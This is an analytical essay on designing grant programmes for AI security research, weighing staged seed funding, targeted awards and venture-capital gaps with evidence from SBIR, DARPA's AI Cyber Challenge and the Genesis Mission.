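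Applying has some value of its own because it makes people think through their plans, but small awards need very short forms. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a 2026 call for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer, offers grants of mostly $100,000 to $2 million. According to the call, the first application should take under an hour for anyone who already has a project in mind. At an hour each, a thousand applications would take 125 working days. The Alignment Project's applicants probably spent more time than that on its second stage alone for every four awards made.

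### The shortage of grantmakers

In May 2026, Coefficient Giving argued that AI safety has a greater shortage of people who can choose grants than of money. It said a new grantmaker would probably direct over $30 million in their first year, and perhaps over $100 million. When it hires one fewer grantmaker, it usually gives out that money a year later.

The argument came in a job advertisement, and it didn't convince the temporary grantmaker from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million, and asked why a funder with money to spare hadn't already given it to them. A Coefficient Giving manager replied that some of these groups want other donors, some could use more money but not well enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standard, and some are waiting for staff to review them. He added that most of the new staff time would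 go into finding gaps and recruiting founders, which takes far longer per dollar granted than answering applications.

Both could be right. Giving more to a well-known organisation takes little time, but finding an unknown team or starting a new one takes a lot. The shortage therefore matters most for grants to new or unknown teams, which are the purpose of a broad round.

A shortage of grantmakers is also a reason to make awards larger, but not to make as few as possible. Suppose that the £30 million fund has one grantmaker, who can investigate fifteen projects a year, and that a project given £x million produces x^0.8 units of value. Fifteen awards of £0.5 million produce 8.6 units and leave £22.5 million unspent. Fifteen awards of £2 million produce 26.1 units, and three of £10 million produce 18.9.

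Sixty awards would need four grantmakers. Even after the fund paid £50,000 per award for selection, sixty awards would produce about a quarter more than fifteen. So the fund should hire the other three grantmakers if it can find good ones, and settle for awards of about £2 million if it can't. Regranting and lotteries are partly ways to deal with the same shortage of grantmakers.

Several broad programmes have recently ended or narrowed. Coefficient Giving closed its AI governance call to free staff time, and UK AISI didn't repeat the Alignment Project. The Foresight Institute has told applicants that it is changing the focus of its security grants and will fund only a few exceptional projects in its third-quarter round. The AI Safety Fund's first administrator announced its own closure in June 2025, and the Frontier Model Forum then took over the fund and reserved the remaining money for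 narrowly defined projects. Only Coefficient Giving cites a lack of staff, so the others may have had different reasons. Whatever the reasons, a fund that starts a broad round now may find fewer others doing the same than it would have in 2025.

### How broad rounds go wrong

Some awards are too small or too short for grantees to finish their projects. The Systemic Safety Grants, the AI Safety Fund's cybersecurity call and AI Forge all give grantees about a year to produce results. If a university takes four months to hire a researcher, the project has eight months left. Fund managers should worry if most budgets come in just below the maximum, because applicants have probably cut their projects to fit, or if final reports consist mainly of plans for another study.

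Duplication is easy to miss when different reviewers read different proposals. Three of the twenty Systemic Safety projects, at Edinburgh, Leeds and King's College London, study how AI agents compete or cooperate. They may complement each other, since the Leeds team works on telecoms, but with only twenty awards, funding three should have been a deliberate choice. Naming specific problems in a call for proposals doesn't prevent duplication. Five of the AI Safety Fund's eleven project titles mention evaluations or benchmarks, which its calls asked for. Before the final decision, staff could write down the main assumption behind each shortlisted project and see how often the same one appears.

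Panels that average their reviewers' scores tend to make safe choices, because a proposal that everyone quite likes beats one that half of them love and half dismiss. AI Forge may also favor safe proposals because each university can submit only one abstract, with a signed endorsement from its administration. Many universities will hold an internal contest first, and a senior professor with a familiar idea will often win it. The rule does reduce the number of applications reviewers have to read. If nearly all of a fund's projects succeed, or every winner has already published the method it proposes, the panel is probably being too careful. One remedy is to let each reviewer pick one project that the others scored badly.

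A seed round is most wasteful when it finds a promising project and has no money for the next step. When the British government announced the Systemic Safety Grants in May 2024, it said the most promising proposals would become longer-term projects and could receive more funding, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government announces £8.5m in grants for AI safety research*. The first phase was worth £4 million of the £8.5 million, with the rest to follow in later phases. By mid-2025 the institute had closed the scheme to applications and the twenty projects were under way, with a year to run.

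The Challenge Fund closed on 1 August 2025, according to the government's procurement site Contracts Finder (2025), and the Alignment Project closed that September. A team that finished its Systemic Safety project with a good result in the first half of 2026 would have found all three closed. The institute may have helped some teams privately, and its new money may pay for others. But a researcher on a one-year contract has usually found another job by then, so a fund should set aside money for follow-on awards before it opens the call.

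## Starting with seed grants and enlarging the best

A fund that sets money aside for follow-on awards can use its seed grants to learn which projects deserve more money. In this approach, called staged funding, the fund makes small awards first and gives larger ones only to projects that pass a test, or gate. The first award only has to show whether a much larger one would probably produce a working defence, so that the fund can abandon a bad idea cheaply. Venture capital rounds work in a similar way.

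The information from seed grants is worth paying for only if projects differ and the fund can't already tell which ones are good. Suppose all sixty projects were alike and followed the curve v = x^0.5. The staged plan described below would produce 31.4 units of value, compared with 42.4 for sixty equal awards.

### Successive halving with £30 million

People who train machine-learning models face a simpler version of this problem. They have many possible settings for a model and don't have the computing power to train it fully with each one. *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2015) analyses a method called successive halving, which Karnin and colleagues proposed in 2013. The algorithm divides the budget equally between rounds. In the first round, every candidate gets the same small amount. The algorithm then drops the half with the worst results and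 shares the next round's budget among the rest, so each survivor's share roughly doubles. It repeats this until one candidate remains.

With sixty projects and £30 million, strict halving would take six rounds of £5 million each, with five reviews between them. The first awards would be about £83,000. A computer can compare training runs in seconds, but reviewers of research grants take weeks and make mistakes, so a fund should use fewer rounds and drop a larger share of projects at each review.

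| Round | Awards | Size of each | Cost | Projects that continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | £0.1 million | £6 million | 15 |
| 2 | 15 | £0.6 million | £9 million | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | £5 million | £15 million | – |

The 45 projects that stop after the first round use £4.5 million in total, while each finalist receives £5.7 million in all. This version spends more in the final round because three equal rounds of £10 million would have left only £3.3 million for each final award.

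### How good the gates have to be

An approach is sound if it would work once the fund had paid for all three rounds. If a sound approach has a 0.8 probability of passing each of the two reviews, its probability of passing both is 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. The fund would therefore reject more than a third of the sound approaches, even with fairly good reviews.

The next table assumes that 2% of the sixty approaches are sound, the same as the success rate used earlier for seed grants.

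| Chance that a sound approach passes each gate | Chance that it passes both | Chance that at least one sound approach gets £5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw (0.25, then 0.2) | 0.05 | 6% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 26% |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 54% |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 62% |
| 1 | 1 | 70% |

Three targeted projects with a 25% chance each gave the fund a 58% chance of at least one success. The staged plan beats that only if each gate passes about 85% of sound approaches.

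Staging does poorly in this comparison mostly because the 25% chance given to each targeted project is generous. With gates of 0.8, each finalist has about a 26% chance of being sound, up from 2% at the start. The fund has spent £15 million to reach roughly the odds that the targeted plan starts with. If its staff can pick projects with a 25% chance by study alone, they don't need the first two rounds. If their picks have only a 10% chance, three targeted projects have a 27% chance of at least one success, and staging is about twice as good. Funders are bad at estimating these chances, so I expect the second case to be common.

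A more lenient first review would save some sound approaches. Letting twenty projects through instead of fifteen would cost another £3 million, more than half of a final award. That might be worth it, because reviewers have the least evidence at this stage and probably make the most mistakes. But the fund will never find out what share of the sound approaches it passed, because rejected projects stop before anyone can tell which were sound.

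The three highest-scoring projects may also be versions of the same idea, so the fund should group projects by their underlying assumptions at the gates too, even if that means passing over a project with a higher score.

### When a cheap test is informative

An award of £0.1 million pays one researcher for about 14 months, or three for about five. That is enough for attackers to spend a week trying to evade a new method of monitoring AI agents. If they succeed easily, the fund has learned something important for very little money. It learns less if they fail, because the method might not work on a larger model.

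For a secure chip, the same award buys only a design on paper, which nobody can test by attacking it. The first gate would then compare designs, and the team with the best design may not build the best chip. Klein's jet engines give a rough idea of the cost of a useful test, since the preliminary model that allowed much better predictions cost at most a tenth of what a developer might spend before the last serious faults appeared. The fund's first award is 2% of a finalist's total, and the first two together are 12%. Judging by the jet engines, the second gate could be quite informative for hardware and the first nearly useless, so hardware projects should enter at the second round or later.

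Early tests also reward quick, shallow results. If funders judge teams at the first gate by how many known attacks their filters stop, a team that tunes an old filter to last month's attacks will beat a team that is working out why filters fail. Successive halving has the same weakness, since it drops a slow starter that would have finished first. One remedy is to have each team state at the outset its biggest doubt about whether its project will work. Funders can then judge the team at the gate by whether it resolved that doubt.

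Human judges may be better at these decisions than the evidence on peer review implies. Sabrina Howell's *Learning from Feedback* (2017) studied 87 competitions for new companies in 17 American states. A later version of the paper reported that judges' rankings strongly predicted which companies succeeded, and that winning a round raised the chance of outside finance by about 35%. The rankings may therefore have predicted success partly because a high ranking helped companies succeed. Howell also found that founders who learned they had ranked low were much more likely to give up. A fund should therefore tell rejected teams how they ranked, because some will stop working on a bad idea sooner.

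### Small first awards at the US Energy Department

The best evidence on staged grants comes from Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR), a programme through which eleven American federal agencies fund research at small firms. In 2013, a Phase 1 award from the Department of Energy paid up to $150,000 for nine months of work to prove a concept. Winners could then compete for a Phase 2 award of up to $1 million over two years.

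Howell's *Financing Innovation* (2017) studies these awards by comparing firms ranked just above and just below the cutoff for winning. Officials ranked the applicants in each competition without knowing how many would win, and a separate office set the cutoff. Firms on either side of it should therefore be similar on average, so later differences between them are probably due to the award. The average competition had 11 applicants and 1.7 winners.

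In Howell's 2014 version, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation*, a Phase 1 award raised a firm's chance of later getting venture capital from 10% to 19%. Howell's 2019 follow-up report for the department, *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy*, covers more than 4,500 firms that applied between 1995 and 2013. In that report, a Phase 1 award increased patents, weighted by later citations, by about 250% relative to an average of 12. It also increased employment by about 19% and revenue by about 15%.

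Phase 2 grants achieved much less. They doubled citation-weighted patents relative to an average of 20, but the effect was no longer statistically significant when Howell included firms that had won before. She found no significant effect on employment, revenue or wages. Taken at face value, the patent estimates mean that a Phase 1 dollar produced about ten times as many citation-weighted patents as a Phase 2 dollar.

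Each competition had too few Phase 2 applicants to compare firms around a cutoff, so Howell compared winners with losers. If winners were better firms to begin with, this method should have overstated Phase 2's benefits, which makes the weak result more striking. However, Phase 2 applicants weren't representative of Phase 1 winners. Almost 40% of Phase 1 winners never applied, and those firms had disproportionately raised venture capital, as Howell explains in NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*. The rules barred firms that had changed their business strategy or were mostly owned by investors, so Phase 2 excluded some of Phase 1's successes.

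I read this as evidence against a badly designed second stage more than against large follow-on awards. A security fund should let a team change its plan between rounds, because one purpose of the first award is to find out whether the plan is wrong. Larger grants can also work. Santoleri and colleagues used the same kind of cutoff to study European Union grants of up to €2.5 million to small firms, and found that winners later invested more.

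The American results are also an imperfect guide for security, because patents and revenue are poor measures of protection. The Phase 1 estimates apply to firms near the cutoff, not the strongest applicants, and may include some benefit from the Phase 2 awards that Phase 1 winners went on to receive. The gains were larger for young firms, and the effect on patents fell by about 20% with each award a firm had already won. This decline supports giving first awards to new teams, although Cohen and colleagues (2026) defend repeat awards in the military part of SBIR as a sign of accumulated capability.

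### Open or specified topics

A staged fund must also decide how precisely to describe what it wants in the first round. In its conventional SBIR competitions, the US Air Force asked for specific things, such as a conductive coating to replace silver paint on aircraft. From 2018 it also ran open competitions, in which firms could propose anything they thought the Air Force might need.

*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) covers 21,365 proposals from 6,701 firms between 2003 and 2019. Its main sample is 2,283 firms that applied in 2017–19 and had never won an SBIR award. Three evaluators scored each proposal, and the study compares outcomes up to early 2023 for firms on either side of the resulting cutoff.

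| Outcome | Effect of winning an open award (percentage points) | Effect relative to the average |
|---|---|---|
| A later military contract outside SBIR | +11.4 | 69% |
| Later venture investment | +12 | 178% |
| A patent | +8.9 | 79% |
| A highly original patent | +7 | 194% |

Winning a conventional award had no positive effect on any of these outcomes, but it did make a firm more likely to win another SBIR award. This suggests that the conventional programme kept funding the same firms without getting new technology from them.

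Open competitions attracted younger firms with fewer defence contracts, which could have explained the difference. But Howell and colleagues also found benefits from open awards among firms that had previously applied to the conventional programme. Winning a conventional award did increase patenting when the topic was less specific.

The study doesn't compare small awards with large ones, and a military contract doesn't show that the technology worked. Many of the open projects adapted commercial products for the military, which is a very large potential customer. A fund that gives grants for attacks on AI safeguards can't offer a customer like that. Howell and colleagues also expect openness to suit modular, widely used technology better than large integrated systems, and AI monitoring tools are closer to the first kind than chips are. For the £30 million fund, the results favour an open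 first round within each area of weakness, with a detailed specification only for the three final awards, when the teams know enough to write one.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's two-year AI Cyber Challenge was a staged contest in AI security. Teams had to build software that finds and repairs flaws in open-source code without human help. The semifinal, in August 2024, had 42 teams, according to Cybersecurity Dive. CyberScoop reports 90, which may include teams that entered but didn't compete. The top seven each won $2 million and a place in the final (DARPA, 2024). The final a year later had another $8.5 million in prizes (DARPA, 2025), so the two stages paid out $22.5 million, or about £17 million.

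Teams earned points for finding a flaw, proving it was real and repairing it correctly, with credit for speed and accuracy, according to Trail of Bits (2025), the firm that came second. The organisers planted 70 flaws in 54 million lines of code. Together, the seven systems found 54 (77%) and repaired 43 (61%), in 45 minutes on average. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts computing and AI model costs for the final at $359,000, or about $152 per successful task.

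The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. They repaired 11 of the 12 in Java programs and none of the six in C. Six is a small sample, but the failures matter because memory errors, which The Great Refactor targets, do so much damage in C. All these figures date from August 2025, and AI models have since improved at this work.

The semifinal had two big advantages as a way to choose finalists. It tested the same skill as the final, and organisers could check the answers because they had planted the flaws. Few other security problems have answers that a funder can plant in advance. The $2 million prizes also supported the finalists' work for another year. We can't tell how many good teams the semifinal rejected, or what DARPA would have got by giving the whole $22.5 million to one contractor.

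Nextgov's *DARPA unveils winners of AI challenge to boost critical infrastructure cybersecurity* (2025) reports that four of the seven systems were available to the public by the day of the results. ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care* says the aim was broad adoption. A hospital still needs someone to run the software and check its repairs, so it was sensible for DARPA to tie extra funding to adoption.

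### The Genesis Mission's two stages

The US Energy Department's Genesis Mission, which uses AI for research in energy and other sciences, is a much larger staged programme outside security. It began in November 2025, and its first call drew over 5,000 submissions, according to *Genesis Mission highlights research advancements*. MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects* reports that the department chose 278 projects in July 2026, 168 led by universities and 87 by national laboratories. Most received Phase I awards.

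A Phase I award pays $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months, and a Phase II award typically pays $6 million to $15 million over three years. The Department of Energy's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Genesis Mission* (2026) says that each Phase I team faces a decision after six months on whether it may compete for Phase II. Only a small fraction will win, and the other projects will end. Phase II teams can combine several Phase I teams, drop members or add outsiders. Allowing these changes is a good rule, since the first round may show that one team has the right idea and another has the right people.

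In October the department made twelve Phase II awards worth $159 million, averaging about $13 million each, and brought the first-year total to 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). The department had let teams apply directly for Phase II if they believed they had already met the goals of Phase I. The twelve projects were not chosen from July's Phase I projects, because applications closed in May, two months before the department announced the first Phase I awards.

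So far, the Genesis Mission has mixed small and large awards rather than making them in sequence. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* lists two earlier Phase II projects, including Prometheus, a $60 million nuclear energy project. Prometheus and the 12 new awards total $219 million, while the roughly 280 Phase I awards total at most $212 million. The department therefore committed at least half the money to large projects before any Phase I team had reached the gate to Phase II.

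Direct entry to the larger grants is reasonable for teams that already have results, and it spares them from repeating a proof of concept. But it leaves less money for teams moving up from seed grants unless the funder reserves some for them.

The timetable is harder to defend. In April the Department of Energy's *Informational Webinar* (2026) gave 17 December 2026 as the date for Phase I teams to apply for Phase II. That is less than five months after the July announcement, but the review comes at least six months after an award starts. Unless the department moves the date, teams will have to apply for the large award before the review that decides whether they can receive it.

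### How staged funding goes wrong

If the review takes two months after a project's money runs out, its best researchers may leave for other jobs, and the fund would then enlarge a project that has lost them. A second-round project with £0.6 million for a year spends £50,000 a month, so keeping all fifteen teams going for those two months would cost £1.5 million, or 5% of the fund. Holding the review in month ten would avoid the gap at no extra cost, though the reviewers would see less evidence. The Genesis Mission does something similar by making its decision six months into a nine-month award. Cohen and colleagues list slow proposal review among the problems of small-business awards at the National Institutes of Health, and complicated procurement among those at the Defense Department.

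Sometimes the follow-on money never comes, as may have happened with the planned second phase of Britain's Systemic Safety Grants. Genesis Phase I teams know that passing their review doesn't guarantee funds, because Congress has to approve the money each year. Even the $60 million for Prometheus is "subject to appropriations", according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Genesis Mission funds AI innovation to speed up safe, affordable nuclear energy* (2026). A private fund can do better by committing the £15 million for its final awards at the start, though it will be tempted to spend some of it on an attractive new applicant in the second year. A government that can't commit future budgets should at least tell applicants, because a team that expects no second award will plan a self-contained project instead of a first step.

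Reviewers may also favour their own earlier choices. Someone who argued for a project in the first round has a reputation to protect in the second, and may treat a disappointing result as a temporary setback. The fund can bring in new reviewers for the second round and have an outside team run the tests. It can also admit one or two projects that didn't receive seed grants. If these regularly beat the seed-funded projects, the first round is doing little to identify the best ones.

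Delay is the most serious problem when attackers are already at work. If the first round lasts nine months, the second lasts twelve, and each review takes two, the finalists begin their main work 25 months after the fund opens. ARIA dropped its £18 million plan for specialised AI about a year and a half after its programme began, because general-purpose models had improved so quickly. Darío Gil, who leads the Genesis Mission, told Congress he could see it failing only if it didn't move fast enough, according to FedScoop's *Energy official emphasizes tempo, accountability in reaching key Genesis Mission goals*.

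The £30 million fund could skip its first round and choose fifteen projects for £0.6 million each based on their applications alone. That would save eleven months and £6 million. If reviewers can judge projects as well from applications as from first-round results, the fund loses nothing. If they can't tell from applications which approaches are sound, the chance that a sound one reaches a final award falls from 54% to 21%. I'd take that risk to counter an attack that is already causing damage, but not to develop a defence that nobody will need for three years.

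## Allowing for what venture investors already fund

Some of the teams that apply to the £30 million fund could raise money from investors instead, and a grant achieves little if it pays for work that a company would have done within months. Investors also have far more to spend. JNS's *Made in Israel* (2026) reports that Pinpoint Search Group, a recruitment firm that tracks funding rounds, counted $12.7 billion (about £9.5 billion) of investment in cybersecurity companies worldwide in the first three quarters of 2026. That is over 300 times the size of the fund, so the fund's managers need to know which work investors already fund and which they don't.

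### Many companies, but most of the money in a few

Venture investors hold many companies because, as Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2015) argue, they can hardly tell the few big successes from the many failures until they have paid for some early work. Riccio (2026) reports in the data firm PitchBook's *Emerging Tech Indicator* that about 0.5% of companies that raised early venture money went on to be worth at least $1 billion, compared with about 4% of those backed by fifteen leading venture firms. PitchBook picks those firms for the success of their past investments, so the gap partly reflects how it chose them. At the 4% rate, an investor with three companies has roughly a 12% chance of owning at least one such winner, and an investor with fifteen has roughly a 46% chance.

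Investors then put most of their money into a few of these companies because they pay in stages. *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* (Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2018) gives the example of a company that needs $4 million for its first stage and has a 20% chance of succeeding at it. If it succeeds, it needs another $10 million for a 40% chance of reaching a value of $100 million. An investor who had to commit all $14 million at the start would lose $6 million on average, because the chance of succeeding at both stages is 8%. An investor who can stop if the first stage fails spends $6 million on average and gets back $8 million.

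With ten such companies, the investor would expect to spend $40 million on first rounds and $20 million on second rounds for the two that did well. Those two would receive $28 million in all, or 47% of the money. Successful companies often raise several more rounds, usually larger, so the share going to apparent winners keeps growing.

In 2025 the leading firms concentrated their money even more than usual. Early rounds involving the fifteen firms reached a record $33.1 billion, but there were 874 deals, fewer than the average of 956 over the previous five years. Three AI developers raised $2 billion each, together 18% of the total.

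Karnofsky's hits-based giving relies on the same reasoning about rare successes as venture investing, but venture investors get a signal that donors don't. When a company raises its next round, new investors decide what to pay for its shares. Because they didn't choose the company the first time, their price is a check on the original investors' judgment, though it can be badly wrong, especially when many investors want to own the same kind of company.

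### Cheaper first bets

In 2006 Amazon began renting out computing power over the internet, so a new web company no longer had to buy servers before it knew whether anyone wanted its product. Ewens and colleagues used this change to study how investors respond when testing a new business becomes cheaper. They compared sectors that gained a lot, such as software and online retail, with sectors that gained little, such as semiconductors and drugs. Their data cover the first venture rounds of 8,961 companies between 2002 and 2010.

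First rounds became about 20% smaller in the sectors that gained, relative to other sectors. The number of companies getting a first round rose from about 375 a year to over 700 in those sectors, and from about 350 to 450 elsewhere. Investors were also 14% less likely to join a new company's board. They backed younger founders, and more of the companies failed. This style of investing is nicknamed "spray and pray".

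The companies that raised a second round had gained 15% to 20% more in value since the first than similar companies in other sectors, so the companies weren't simply worse. This fits the paper's rule that a first round is worth paying for only if its chance of going well is at least X/(sV − Y), where X is the cost of the first round, Y the cost of the second, V the value of a success, and s the chance of success in the second round. In the example above, that minimum is 4/30, or 13%. If the first round costs $2 million instead of $4 million, the minimum falls to 7%, and a company with a 10% chance becomes worth backing.

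Cheaper first rounds also let an investor hold more companies while putting a larger share of the money into the ones that continue. At $2 million each, ten first rounds cost $20 million, and the two companies that continue receive 60% of everything the investor spends.

The evidence is fairly convincing because first rounds shrank mainly in the sectors that could use rented computing. Leaving out 2009, the worst year of the financial crisis for venture investment, made no real difference to the result. Two of the three researchers advise and invest in a venture firm that supplied some of the data, but the findings don't make investors look good, since they gave less supervision to inexperienced founders who probably needed more.

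Investors kept funding sectors where a first test stayed expensive, but those sectors' share of newly funded companies fell from 48% to 39%. Ewens and colleagues mention renewable energy and cancer treatments as work that gets relatively little venture money because testing an idea takes so long and costs so much. Secure chips have the same problem, so a fund looking for gaps in venture funding might start there, with awards larger than a typical seed grant.

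### AI security investment in 2026

Crunchbase, which keeps a database of private companies and their investors, counted $855 million in more than 150 seed rounds of AI-focused security companies by late July 2026, an average of less than $5.7 million a round. Crunchbase put investment in all cybersecurity companies at $10.6 billion for the first half of the year. Pinpoint's figures work out to only about $7.4 billion for the same period, so the two firms evidently count different things and neither total is exact. Pinpoint then counted $5.26 billion in the third quarter, the most in any quarter since 2022, according to Jewish News' *Israeli cyber startups attract nearly half of all global sector funding* (2026).

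DataTribe, which invests in young cybersecurity companies, found that the number of cybersecurity seed deals fell in the second quarter and that 81% of all venture money went into rounds of $100 million or more, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents are changing where cybersecurity seed funding lands* (2026). The number of seed deals dipped again in the third quarter, according to Help Net Security's *AI security took more than one in three cybersecurity seed funding deals* (2026).

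These accounts are consistent. Crunchbase's total is the money AI security start-ups raised, while DataTribe's decline is in the number of deals across all of cybersecurity. The 81% covers every industry, including AI developers that raised billions, so it doesn't measure how concentrated security funding is. AI security's share of cybersecurity seed deals also rose from nearly a quarter to more than a third between the second and third quarters. Since the total number of cybersecurity seed deals dipped only slightly, the number of AI security deals must have gone up.

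Money is concentrated within AI security too. Ten companies working on the security of AI agents had raised a total of $3.6 billion by late March, according to Software Strategies Blog (2026). Two of them, Cyera and Saviynt, accounted for about $2.8 billion. Cyera is a data-security company that now also tracks what AI agents do, so some of its money probably paid for work that has little to do with AI. In the Israeli figures for the third quarter, five of 26 rounds similarly supplied half of the $2.4 billion.

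Some first rounds have been huge, although the cloud study would lead us to expect smaller ones if AI tools have made software cheaper to build. SecurityWeek reports a $100 million seed round for Ent, whose software is designed to infer what a user or AI agent intends before they do something risky. That round is two and a half times the size of the £30 million fund. Investors may be paying extra for experienced founders, or competing to get into a fashionable field before prices rise further.

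After the seed round, a company has to find customers quickly. DataTribe says a strong company now has about $3 million in annual subscription revenue when it raises its Series A, up from a rule of thumb of $1 million a few years ago. More companies are raising seed rounds, but the number of Series A deals across all industries has barely changed since early 2025. A start-up that spends two years on research with no obvious buyer will struggle to raise a Series A.

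### Products that companies will buy

RunSybil raised $40 million, about the size of the £30 million fund, for AI agents that break into companies' software to find its weaknesses (Goldman, 2026, *AI cybersecurity startup RunSybil, founded by OpenAI’s first security hire*). Zenity raised $125 million in August to control which actions a company's AI agents may take, before they take them. Both have obvious customers, because a company that lets an AI assistant read its customer records has a lot to lose if someone tricks the assistant into leaking them.

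Expensive hardware can also attract investors if a rich customer needs it. Newcomer's *Venture Investors See Big Promise in AI-Native Cybersecurity Startups* describes Cylake, which raised a $45 million seed round to build hardware-based networks for governments and defence contractors whose data is too sensitive for the cloud. A project with a high minimum cost therefore doesn't necessarily need a grant.

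DataTribe compared 98 cybersecurity start-ups that raised seed rounds in 2025 with companies' security budgets for 2026. AI ranked first in both, according to Help Net Security's *Cyber valuations climb as capital concentrates, AI security expands*. Staff training and outsourced security services also ranked high in the budgets, but few of the start-ups offered them. Firms that sell outsourced services tend to earn steady income in a competitive market, while venture investors want rapid growth. So a shortage of venture money doesn't always mean a need is unmet, since ordinary businesses may already be meeting it.

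### Work without a paying customer

Maintaining free software is the clearest case of valuable work that investors don't fund. When AI models find a flaw in PHP or in an SSH program, start-ups can sell tools that detect it, but a volunteer may still have to check and release the fix. Anyone can then use the fixed version without paying, so each user has a reason to wait for someone else to fund the volunteer, and an investor can't earn anything by funding the work. A seed grant could pay for it.

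Customers will buy some protection against rare disasters, but too little. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a foreign government steals a powerful model's weights. The theft would cost the developer £200 million and everyone else £5 billion. Preventing it is worth £2 million a year to the developer and £52 million a year to society as a whole. The developer will buy a £1 million product, but it won't buy a defence that costs £20 million a year unless the law requires it or someone else pays.

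Good evidence about security products is also hard to sell. Buyers would benefit from an independent test of which products stop attacks, but a company won't pay to publish a test that its own product might fail, and each buyer would rather read the results than fund them. A grant funder can therefore do useful work even in a crowded market, and the test becomes more valuable as more companies make similar claims. Around 20 of the 26 Israeli rounds went to companies working on AI agents, machine identities or infrastructure for AI, and the news outlet CTech noted that many start-ups were tackling similar problems. With £0.5 million, a team of three attackers could spend two months on each of a dozen products.

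### Combining public money with private capital

Some programmes try to combine grants with investment. When the Alignment Project began in July 2025, it offered grants, up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, and venture capital from private funders for commercial work on alignment. A team could in principle use a grant to test an idea, then sell shares to fund turning it into a product. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists Halcyon Futures and the Safe AI Fund among the coalition's members, but doesn't specify which members would invest, how much they had available or what terms they would offer. The 60 awards that followed were grants, so they don't show whether the investment part works.

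Britain's Sovereign AI Fund buys shares in companies, with £60 million from the October package. If a company does well, the government can sell its shares and spend the money again, which it can't do after a grant. But a fund that needs a return will tend to avoid free software and independent testing, just as private investors do.

Procurement can support a slightly wider range of work, because the government decides what it wants to buy. A contract worth £1 million a year would provide over 40% of the $3 million in revenue that DataTribe associates with a strong Series A. The government could also pay for protection against disasters that no single company would insure itself against. Whether the £80 million procurement budget does this depends on what officials ask for. If they ask for the best existing tool for monitoring AI agents, they will mostly be one more customer in a busy market.

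The main objection to these arrangements is that a public investor that waits for private investors to approve a company will usually choose one that could have raised the money anyway. For example, SecurityWeek's *AI Security Firm JetStream Launches With $34 Million in Seed Funding* reports that the company's seed round was oversubscribed, meaning that investors wanted more shares than it was selling. A public fund that joined that round would probably have replaced a private investor without increasing the amount of security work.

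Supporters of mixed funding can reply that paying customers also test a product. A bank that buys a product and renews the contract a year later has shown that its staff can install it and tolerate using it, which isn't true of many grant-funded tools. The renewal is good evidence of usability, but a year without a break-in is weak evidence of security, and the bank has little reason to care about harm to people who aren't its customers. A public investor should therefore ask for an independent attack trial as well as sales figures.

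The timing of public money also matters. Howell's study of the US Energy Department found that a small first award nearly doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital, so public funders can fund firms before investors do. The £30 million fund would probably do better with early grants, or with contracts for things nobody else is buying, than with shares in companies that already have enough investors.

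### Would a company do this anyway, and by when?

Before making any award, the fund should ask whether venture investors would finance the project anyway. It can start with the applicants, who may already have approached investors and can say why they were turned down. A rejection because the project might not work suggests a different gap from a rejection because nobody would buy the product. The fund could then ask two or three cybersecurity investors, and someone who works on security at a large AI company, about the project. Investors will often say what they would never fund, even though they have little reason to reveal their best plans.

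The big AI companies matter here as much as the start-ups do. In early 2026 Anthropic released Claude Code Security, a tool that searches software for flaws and suggests fixes. Shares in the large security companies CrowdStrike and Zscaler fell by more than 10% in the following days. Clayton Petty, an investor who focuses on cybersecurity, told Newcomer that the tool threatens products for testing applications but not those for checking identities. A team seeking a grant for another code scanner should be able to explain what its scanner would do that Anthropic's tool and its successors won't.

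The date matters because a grant can be worth making even when a company would eventually do the work. Suppose a defence will be useful for the next four years and a grant would get it finished in one. If nobody else would build it, the grant adds 36 months of protection. If a company would finish it in 18 months, the grant adds only six. If these two outcomes are equally likely, the average is 21 months. The benefit also depends on who could afford the company's version. If that version would certainly arrive in 18 months but only 40% of the people who need it could afford it, a free grant-funded version would still add an average of 24 months of protection per person.

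For most problems, the fund should probably turn down a project that a company is likely to finish within a year of the grant-funded version, unless the grant would make the result available to many more people. Getting the result six months sooner might be enough to justify a grant if attackers are already exploiting the weakness. When the fund turns down a project, it might still pay for a free version or for an outside test of the company's claims.

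A start-up's announcement that it is working on a problem isn't strong evidence that it will solve it. The start-up may run out of money before its Series A, or drop the difficult part because customers want something simpler. The fund should ask what the company has already released, who uses it, and how long its money will last. It could also offer to buy and publish the software of start-ups that are closing. Much of it won't be worth having, but the fund might occasionally get a working tool for far less than £0.5 million.

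## Judging whether the money was well placed

A few years after making its awards, the £30 million fund will want to know whether it chose well. It can't simply count successes, because three targeted projects and sixty seed grants have different aims, and some of the work would have happened without the fund's money.

### Different measures for different programmes

A targeted project has a specification, so the fund can check whether the result meets it. For the £10 million login program, the main questions are whether independent attackers broke in and whether the team finished on time and within budget. The fund should also count how many servers run the program, though high adoption can't make up for a failed attack trial.

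One project's result is weak evidence of whether funding it was a good decision. If each targeted project has a 25% chance of success, three sensible choices will all fail 42% of the time. A reviewer should therefore ask whether 25% was a reasonable estimate when the managers made it. With many projects, the reviewer can also test the estimates against the results. If staff gave ten projects an 80% chance each and only three succeeded, they were almost certainly overconfident, because bad luck alone would produce a result that poor less than once in a thousand times.

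Counting failures is nearly useless for judging a broad portfolio. Sixty seed grants with a 2% chance of success each produce 58.8 failures on average. If the fund chose twice as well, so that each grant had a 4% chance, the average would be 57.6. The second portfolio would be worth about twice as much, but a reviewer couldn't tell the two apart by their failures. The reviewer should instead add up the value of everything the portfolio produced, which mostly means valuing its best one or two results, and compare the total with the cost of all sixty grants.

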